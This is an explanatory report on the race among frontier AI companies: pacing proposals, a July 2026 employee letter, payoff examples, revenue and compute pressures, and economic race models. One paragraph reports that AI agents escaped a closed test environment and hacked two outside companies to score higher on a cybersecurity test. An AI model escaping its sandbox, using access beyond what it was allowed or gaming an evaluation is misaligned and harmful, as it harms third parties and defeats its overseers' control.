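# Competition among AI companies, and whether new incentives can make them slow down

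## What is the race between AI companies, and what would slowing down mean?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and they compete hard in what many people in the industry call a race. During 2026, many executives and researchers in the industry said publicly that development might have to slow down so that safety work could catch up, but that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Whether they are right about the second point depends largely on what a company gains by going fast, and whether anyone can change that incentive.

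### The companies and the race

In this report, an AI model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so it usually loses the label within months as newer models overtake it. A frontier company builds frontier models.

In December 2026 the three leading companies are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that power it; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. On November 17 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon next at 60 points (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The gaps change quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current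 version of its index on October 27, Google's best entry had 50 points, eight fewer than the leader.

Several other companies are close enough to the leaders to be in the race. Meta's Muse Wonder Full came first on one of the nine tests in the October index. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported in *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) that its August model had equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on an earlier version of the index. The strongest Chinese models, including Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek's models, are mostly open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro performed as well as the best closed model had 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These figures cover only public models, and the leading companies may have better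 ones in private. But if a leading company stopped improving its public models for three months while the others continued, it could expect an open-weight model to catch up.

A race is competition in which a company gains by being ahead of its rivals, so each goes faster because the others do. Companies in most industries compete without racing in this sense. When OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below the model before it, that was ordinary competition, and customers gained from it. Patents can create a race, because two firms may make the same discovery a week apart and only one of them gets the patent. The prize in a race is what a company gains by arriving first, beyond what it would get by arriving later. If the prize is small, a company that spends an extra three months on testing loses about three months of sales, but if the prize is large, it may lose most of what it hoped to win.

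Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that competitive pressure by default favors whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. Other people bear part of that risk, so the companies' speed is not only their own concern. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that on July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small. The larger worry is shared risk, the chance of a disaster that would hurt every company and everyone else, whoever caused it. A company's own caution removes only part of the danger it faces, because another company's mistakes could still harm it.

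### What slowing down could mean

People use "slowing AI down" to mean either pausing or pacing. A pause is a complete but temporary stop to work that makes models more capable. An open letter called for one in 2023. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for pacing and added that progress would still seem fast. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable.

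Pacing also needs a measure of speed, since a company can be slow by one measure and fast by another. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. Such work is difficult to define because a company under pressure could relabel it as safety work or product development. Counting everything a company does as capability work would close that loophole, but it would also restrict the safety research that the extra time is meant to allow. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some kinds of work, but they would rather count a harmless project by mistake than miss a real capability project.

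Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another yardstick in November 2026. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it, companies would adopt "common limits" based partly on how well a model predicts text before its later training. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

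Who has promised to slow down matters just as much. Unilateral restraint means that one company slows down while its rivals have promised nothing. A common rule is a limit on speed that binds every frontier company. Much of what the companies have offered falls between the two. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This conditional offer commits Anthropic to nothing while the others carry on. Pachocki's limits would be the same for every company, but each would adopt them individually, so they would become a common rule only if someone could enforce them.

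### The letter of July 2026

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. Their one request to the US government was to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wanted the means to slow down later if necessary, and did not ask any company to do so immediately.

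The same text includes the admission, which has shaped the debate since, that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explained that the employees had turned to the government because a company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, whereas a neutral body could check that a slowdown was happening and hold all the companies to the same rules.

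A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list of signatories on the first day. It had 1,134 names: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from all other employers. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by August 2. Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google had signed. These are small shares of the workforce, but the signatories included some of the most senior people in the field: Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Mowshowitz remarked on the absence of SpaceXAI.

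OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, as Axios reported. The endorsements are some evidence that the competitive pressure is real, because the companies are best placed to know what pressure they are under and rivals seldom agree in public. But signing required little of them, and a company with no intention of slowing down would also have reason to endorse the letter, because the sentence about competitive pressure gives it an excuse not to act alone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, objected that the wording was too mild, writing that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge was safe, the bridge would close immediately.

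### An example with two companies

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Two companies, A and B, each choose between Slow and Race without knowing the other's choice. If both go slow, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, which is less than if both go slow, because neither gains ground on the other and both live with a higher shared risk. The numbers stand for everything a company cares about, including its own safety. The table gives A's result in each case, and B's table would look the same. The last row is used in a later step.

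| A's choice | B goes slow | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 3 | 1 |
| A races | 4 | 2 |
| A races and pays a charge of 2 | 2 | 0 |

If B goes slow, A gets 3 by going slow and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by going slow and 2 by racing. Either way, A gets one more point by racing, so A races without having to guess what B will do. B reasons in the same way. Both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both going slow.

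This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If A switched to Slow while B kept racing, A would fall from 2 to 1. Trust would not solve the problem either, because even if A were certain that B would go slow, A would get 4 by racing and only 3 by going slow.

Suppose a government now charges each company 2 points for racing. Racing against a slow rival then brings 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 a company gets by going slow too. Racing against a racing rival brings 2 − 2 = 0, which is less than the 1 it gets by going slow. Going slow is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so both companies go slow, each gets 3, and neither pays the charge. Any charge above 1 would have the same effect, because without a charge racing brings only 1 point more than going slow.

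The charge has to apply to both companies. If A had to pay and B did not, perhaps because B was in another country, A would go slow and B would race. A would end with 1 and B with 4, leaving A worse off than before the charge.

A charge on speed is one of four levers in the example, and a reward for caution is another. Paying each company 2 for going slow raises the top row of the table to 5 and 3, so Slow is again the better choice in both columns. The arithmetic is the same as for the charge, but somebody has to keep paying the reward for as long as it succeeds.

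The prize for racing alone can also shrink. In the example, the company that races alone ends up 3 points ahead of the other. If it had to give the other company 1.5 of its 4 points, both would finish with 2.5. Racing alone would then bring less than going slow together (2.5 against 3), and a company whose rival raced would do better by going slow than by racing too (2.5 against 2). Going slow would be the better choice whatever the other company did, without any charge or reward from outside.

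The remaining option is a common rule, which removes the choice instead of changing its payoffs. If both companies must do the same thing, the only possible outcomes are 3 points each or 2 points each, and both would vote for 3. Keeping the rule is harder than agreeing to it, because A still gains a point by cheating as long as B obeys. Someone therefore has to be able to detect and punish cheating. The tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls for would serve this purpose.

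The table shows only what the two companies get. If rivalry among companies led a government to fund safety research or medical uses of AI, with results open to all, the public could benefit even if both companies kept racing. Such funding has to be judged by what the research achieves rather than by whether it slows the companies.

This conclusion depends on the four numbers, and the example assumes, without showing, that real companies' payoffs follow the same pattern. There are more than two real companies, they choose repeatedly, and they can slow down a little instead of choosing only between racing and going slow. They may also fear a disaster enough to change the order of the payoffs. If the danger to itself made racing alone worth only 2.5 to each company, its best reply to a slow rival would be to go slow, but its best reply to a racing rival would still be to race. Both going slow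 would then be an equilibrium, and so would both racing. The two companies could hold back without any charge or reward, provided that each had good reason to believe the other would.

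## What pushes the companies to go fast?

In the two-company example, a company has two separate reasons to race. It gains a point by getting ahead of a slow rival, and it avoids losing a point by keeping up with a fast one. Real companies face both pressures. Customers and investors mostly punish a company for falling behind, while the prospect of automating AI research offers a large reward for getting ahead.

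### Customers who can leave

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. About four fifths of it came from businesses that pay by usage, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Much of this revenue comes without a long-term commitment, and customers can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A business that finds a rival's model better at writing software can therefore move its spending soon after that model appears. Anthropic has tried to keep customers by offering lower prices to those who sign for several years and promise a minimum spend. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the third quarter alone.

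That quarter gives some idea of how much a company loses by falling behind. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, when by the same figures it had more than doubled. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slower growth to a period when Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than its rivals', and also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip. One quarter of data is not enough to separate these explanations. If weaker models were the cause, Anthropic lost some potential growth, but its revenue still rose quickly.

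OpenAI has also lost ground. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic overtook it on revenue while OpenAI's losses widened. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code became a hit, and OpenAI soon answered with an update to its own tool, Codex (Axios, *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning*, 2026).

### Many developers, few leaders

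AI companies can lose customers only if those customers have alternatives, and the number of alternatives has grown. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries), reports that 9 developers were building language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. If the two counts cover the same companies, the average developer went from offering two or three models to nearly ten, so much of the growth came from existing developers adding versions.

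The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it, because building a leading model costs so much. It also tracks what it calls the AI economic frontier, the best model available at each price. The number of developers with a model on that frontier rose from two to eight in three years. A developer can get there with a modest model at a very low price, so the figure does not mean that eight companies could build the most capable model. Customers who want the very best model still have only a few companies to choose from, far fewer than customers with simple needs.

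A company usually keeps its place on the economic frontier for only a few months. If rivals catch up that quickly, releasing a better model brings only limited gains. But a company that doesn't improve its models during those months can lose its place. Ordinary competition for customers therefore gives companies a stronger reason to keep up than to pull far ahead.

### Investors and the bills to come

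Frontier companies have to order computing capacity years before they know how much of it they will sell. By November 2026 Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, which is more than the $67.2 billion Anthropic would take in over a year if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level.

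The bills get larger after the first year. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the total to arise before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves about $381 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or roughly $117 billion a year. Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay even if it never uses the capacity. In a passage of the filing that Kahn quotes, Anthropic says "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash these commitments require.

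Anthropic is not short of money today. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of that, and had brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that the AI giants need more investment because their revenue is not keeping pace with their spending. That describes Anthropic's coming years better than its past year. OpenAI is in a similar position. In February, Axios put its long-term obligations at more than $1.4 trillion.

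Rivalry helps explain why the commitments are so large. Amodei said in December 2025 that if Anthropic bought too little capacity, customers might go to competitors, and if it bought too much, revenue might not cover the cost. Anthropic plans around a cautious growth forecast that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Even with that caution, it has signed contracts that it can honor only by growing quickly.

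Both companies have also considered raising money through an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic held its IPO on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the sale, its executives had to reassure major investors who were worried about the slower third quarter, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. A company that had deliberately held back a model would have faced harder questions from investors.

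Investors cannot simply order Anthropic to go faster, however. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for the share sale, says the law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of other people it affects and with its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that shareholders decide, so new shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. New shareholders can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again.

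OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 is more direct evidence that investors don't set the pace. Some analysts argued that whichever of OpenAI and Anthropic listed first could have a decisive advantage, because investors might not have the appetite for two enormous offerings, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave the order less weight, since investors already knew both companies well. OpenAI let Anthropic go first. Altman said in September that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment" to list and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so, as Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. He added that the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders.

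OpenAI also had commercial reasons to postpone its listing. It had raised $122 billion in March, and Altman had reportedly considered a delay to list at more than $1 trillion, according to *오픈AI, 상장 내년으로 늦추나* (박, 2026). The postponement did not visibly slow its model releases either, since GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by mid-November.

In September, the heads of several frontier companies called for a slowdown, and AI shares fell in the week that followed. Martin, a former Treasury official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the market's reaction in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* as a strong incentive against slowing down. Martin noted that AI investment could reach 2.5% of the US economy in 2027, and concluded that a decision that hurt these companies commercially would probably hurt the whole economy.

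But talk of slowing down does not always put investors off. When Anthropic listed in November, its shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, even though US share indexes were at a seven-month low (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Buyers may have agreed with Amodei's call for pacing, or noticed that Anthropic did not plan to slow down alone.

### Competition for researchers

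Few people can build a frontier model, and the OECD lists their skills among the inputs that a few companies could come to control. Frontier companies pay staff partly in shares, so a company that falls behind has less to offer them. Anthropic's employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Researchers may also prefer to work wherever the best models are, whatever the pay.

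This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect, and some researchers want the opposite. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what Coxon saw as a race with OpenAI toward systems that people might not be able to control. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning but argued that the company was doing its best. One resignation is weak evidence, but more than a thousand employees had signed the July letter. If enough of them would choose an employer for its caution, slowing down could help a company compete for staff.

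### The hope of automating AI research first

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The next step would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Many people in the industry expect the first company that achieves this to gain a growing lead over the rest. As Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing, the company described recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan and warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning may overstate what Anthropic's leaders expect, though it does show that they consider the possibility serious enough to tell investors about.

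Companies have a strong reason to go fast if they believe that automated research could turn a short lead into a lasting one. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every twelve months. A company with a three-month lead is then about 19% ahead, since 2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead makes the company eight times as capable by that measure, since 2^3 = 8. The follower will still reach the leader's present level in three months, but the leader can do far more in that time, including winning customers and buying up scarce computing power, which could make its lead last.

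The calculation assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader's methods and that a shortage of computing power does not hold the leader back. Neither assumption is certain. The OECD lists self-improving models as one of several ways an early lead could grow, along with the data a company collects from its users and the difficulty of switching to another supplier. So far, though, the OECD has found that the number of developers on the economic frontier has grown and that none stays there for long. A permanent lead would break that pattern, but companies may still race for one because they are motivated by how large they believe the prize to be.

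This belief also makes it harder for a company to decide when to slow down. As automation gets closer, extra months for safety work become more valuable, but so does each month of lead the company would give up.

### Fear of China

American companies compete with Chinese developers as they do with one another, and the best Chinese developers are close behind. Political fear of losing to China adds to the pressure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, according to Axios, that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

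An official who believes this has a reason to oppose any rule that would let the American companies slow down together. The fear can therefore keep the companies racing one another even if none of them thinks much about China when it sets a release date. Bessent's remark is evidence of the government's view, but only weak evidence of what the companies would do if China were further behind. Whether Chinese competition rules out a slowdown depends on what kind of common rule is possible.

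### Would a company without rivals go as fast?

Rivalry may not account for most of the speed, even though all these pressures exist. If one company owned every frontier model, its customers could not leave for a better one, and it would not have to fear that someone else would automate research first. It would still have several reasons to hurry.

Demand is the most obvious pressure. Businesses would pay for better models even if only one company sold them, and that company could charge more than it could with competitors. It would also still have to pay for the data centers it had ordered. Its models would improve even if it did nothing to speed itself up, because chips would keep providing more computing power for the money and researchers would keep finding better training methods. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that such algorithmic progress had contributed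 more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years.

The founders' beliefs can also push companies to go fast. Anthropic's stated public purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases has a reason to want it soon, even without competitors. Martin described a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the view that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. That view makes holding back seem pointless, but only because someone else might go ahead.

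Economic theory gives one reason to expect a company without rivals to move more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that it earns $10 billion a year from its present model and would earn $12 billion from a better one. Releasing the better model a year early gains it only $2 billion, because most of the new sales replace old ones. Economists call this the replacement effect. A challenger with no existing sales could gain up to $12 billion by releasing the same model first, and the established company would then stand to lose its $10 billion. Competition can therefore make releasing the model a year early worth several times as much.

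Competition can also slow progress. It divides scarce chips and researchers among companies that repeat one another's work, and it lowers prices, which leaves less profit to spend on research. The OECD estimates that the price of using a language model of a given quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A single company with all the chips and researchers might move faster than any of today's companies, if it wanted to.

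### Telling the causes apart

If rivalry sets the pace, companies should bring releases forward when a competitor is about to overtake them, and releases should come in clusters. OpenAI's quick response to Claude Code fits this. But companies that receive new chips at about the same time may also finish their models at about the same time, so clusters alone are weak evidence of rivalry. A setback that affected only one company, such as a failed training run, would be a better test. If the other companies then took longer over their own testing, they must have been hurrying because of rivalry. If they carried on as before, they were probably already going as fast as their chips and methods allowed, or as fast as they wanted to.

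In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent serving customers, according to Kahn. Present demand is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the company moves fast, but the spending could come from fear of rivals, the founders' hopes for what the next models could do, or both.

Comparing the companies suggests that pressure from investors is not the main reason they go fast. Google can pay for its models from its advertising business, OpenAI has put off its stock market listing, and Anthropic's founders can outvote their shareholders. If investor pressure were the main reason, at least one of these companies should have felt free to go noticeably slower, and none has. All three face rivals, but they also have access to similar chips and much of the same published research, so the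 comparison cannot show that rivalry is the cause.

The best evidence for rivalry is that companies will take some safety steps alone but others only if their competitors do too. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic commits in its filing to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, whatever its rivals do. The rest of Amodei's pacing plan depends on the whole industry taking part. Letting in evaluators does little to reduce a company's lead, whereas slowing its research could reduce it a great deal. A company that raced only because it believed in the benefits of AI would have no reason to care whether the others slowed down too. Some companies' safety policies similarly allow them to relax their own rules if a competitor does so first. These are still statements of intent, and a company would naturally avoid promising to give up revenue in a filing written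 to sell shares.

The evidence suggests that rivalry explains why companies refuse to slow down better than it explains how fast they can go. Chips, algorithms and money set the upper limit, and demand would push even a company without rivals toward it. With rivals, any company that stays below that limit risks being overtaken. If so, an agreement that removed this fear could allow companies to slow down somewhat. But Anthropic would still have to find the money for its $70.7 billion bill for the coming year, even if it slowed down under such an agreement.

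## How much faster do rivals go than they would together?

Nobody can observe the AI industry without its rivalry, so economists have built mathematical models of the race in which they can remove the rivalry and calculate how fast the same companies would go. The early models explain why competitors accept more danger than they would choose together. A model from November 2026 also estimates that a stretch of AI development taking 18 months in a race would take 69 months if the companies set their speed jointly. That estimate depends on untested assumptions.

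### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later models of the AI race still build on it.

Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When e is 0, a rival's success is as good to the team as its own, and when e is 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

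Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

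Having more rivals gives a team less reason to be careful, because it is less likely to win and so its own shortcuts are less likely to be the ones that cause a disaster. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five teams choose a safety level of s = 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know more. With the same µ and e, those formulas give these chances of disaster:

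| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. If everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until the runner-up no longer wants to undercut it. The smaller its lead, the more it has to cut. At e = 1, a leader whose skill is only 0.1 above the runner-up's chooses a safety level of 0.1 and therefore runs a 90% risk of disaster.

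These effects have exceptions. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters far more than risk-taking, extra teams make the outcome safer, because a weak team that took risks is unlikely to beat a large field. At µ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. When skill and enmity both matter little, the outcome can be safer if teams know everyone's skill than if they know only their own.

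Today's frontier companies can learn a good deal about each other's released models from public tests, which puts them closer to the last row of the table than to the first. More secrecy would not necessarily make them safer, though. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that the teams in this model choose only once, so none of them can see a rival slow down and do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, where companies can respond to each other, quick and reliable information can help them stop.

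### More companies, less safety

In the 2013 model, safety lowers a team's score in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead treats safety as a use of money and chips. Its firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down.

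If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. The earlier model helps explain why. A firm with many rivals is less likely to be the one that builds AGI, so its spending on safety is less likely to matter, while spending on speed still improves its chances.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm once the number of firms passes a critical level, because the likely harm then outweighs the likely profit. The firms race anyway. Dziuda, one of the coauthors, explained in an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

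An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, disaster is worth −200 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 40% whoever builds AGI. Even a firm sure of winning would then expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, which is worse than if nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while its rival goes ahead expects −80. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 0.5 × 60 − 80 = −50. Joining is therefore better by 30, and would still be better if the firm's entry raised the chance of disaster from 40% to 50%.

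The argument depends on each company believing that somebody else will build the technology anyway, the fatalism that Martin described. If one firm's withdrawal could stop the race, withdrawing would be worth 0 instead of −80, and no firm would join. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which rivals deploy early if the winner gains a large enough advantage, however large the catastrophe could be.

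So executives who warn about AI while hurrying to build it may be consistent, even when they also ask for rules that would bind their own companies.

If each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the critical number. When there are few firms, the extra resources can make a disaster less likely, because firms spend part of them on safety. Limiting every company's chips could then make a disaster more likely. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The economists also saw merit in a public project that put safety first.

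Other models complicate the case for fewer companies. A year before co-writing the AGI paper, Polborn reached the opposite result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, competitors push an unsafe activity toward an unknown threshold beyond which none of them survives. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can make companies release AI too early, but can also make them wait to learn from a rival's experiments. In all these models, rivals choose differently from companies acting together, but the models differ on whether a race among six is worse than a race among three.

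### A model with dates

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to calculate how much faster rival AI companies go than they would together in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan took the setting from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work.

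Each of three companies chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research during this period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. Its speed is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the company's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Gan sets ε to one half, so four times as much computing power makes research only twice as fast. The term φ(F) represents recursive self-improvement, the help that researchers get from their own AI models, and it grows tenfold over the period. Progress therefore starts slowly and then speeds up. A company that puts half its computing power into research needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and 3 months for the second.

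Safety knowledge, S, grows at the speed

dS/dt = σ(F) × y(s)

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. At the usual 5%, y equals 1. A larger share raises it, though less than in proportion. The term σ(F) is the amount of protection that a month of research produces, and Gan keeps it at 0.086 throughout.

The hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, is

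λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Catastrophe here means a disastrous failure or a loss of human control over AI. The term h(F) is the danger from a model that people are already using. It depends on how capable the model is, and it continues until they stop using it. The next term is the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the usual share multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36.

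If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

In these equations, a company that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger at that level. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, meaning how much one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. At racing speed it is 0.083, enough to lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add exposure, and neither rivals nor companies acting together would slow down.

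### The prize and the shared risk

Two forces make rivals in this model go faster than they would together. One is the contest for the prize. A company that arrives a year before a rival has about 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning it. With a one-year lead over two equally fast rivals, the company would win 55% of the time instead of a third. But if all three arrived a year earlier, nobody's chances would change, so the group would gain nothing from the extra speed.

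The other force is shared risk. A company that speeds up endangers its rivals as well as itself, but it considers only its own expected loss, which is a third of the total.

Arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75% to a company, 0.25% because money now is better than money later and 2.5% because its chance of winning the prize improves. Since the company counts only a third of the expected losses, it will accept another month of delay only if that month reduces the total hazard by at least three times as much, or 0.0825. Companies that set a common speed would ignore the 2.5%, because nobody's chances would change, and they would count all the losses. They would accept any month of delay that reduced the hazard by at least 0.0025, a threshold 33 times lower.

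### From 18 months to 69

Gan calculated the speed at which companies would stop accelerating in each situation. The 37-month figure in the table follows from the paper's formula for arrival dates, and the other figures are Gan's.

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rivals | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
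| Three companies that count all the losses but still compete for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Three companies with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the table maximizes the companies' joint profits. The model leaves out harm to everyone else, which would be a reason to go even slower, and the benefits of AI to its users, which would be a reason to go faster. Joint profit alone would lead the companies to go almost four times slower than they do as rivals. They would use about 1/1,700 of their computing power for capability research, which is closer to a pause than to what most advocates of pacing have in mind. Capability keeps growing in the model mainly because computing power does.

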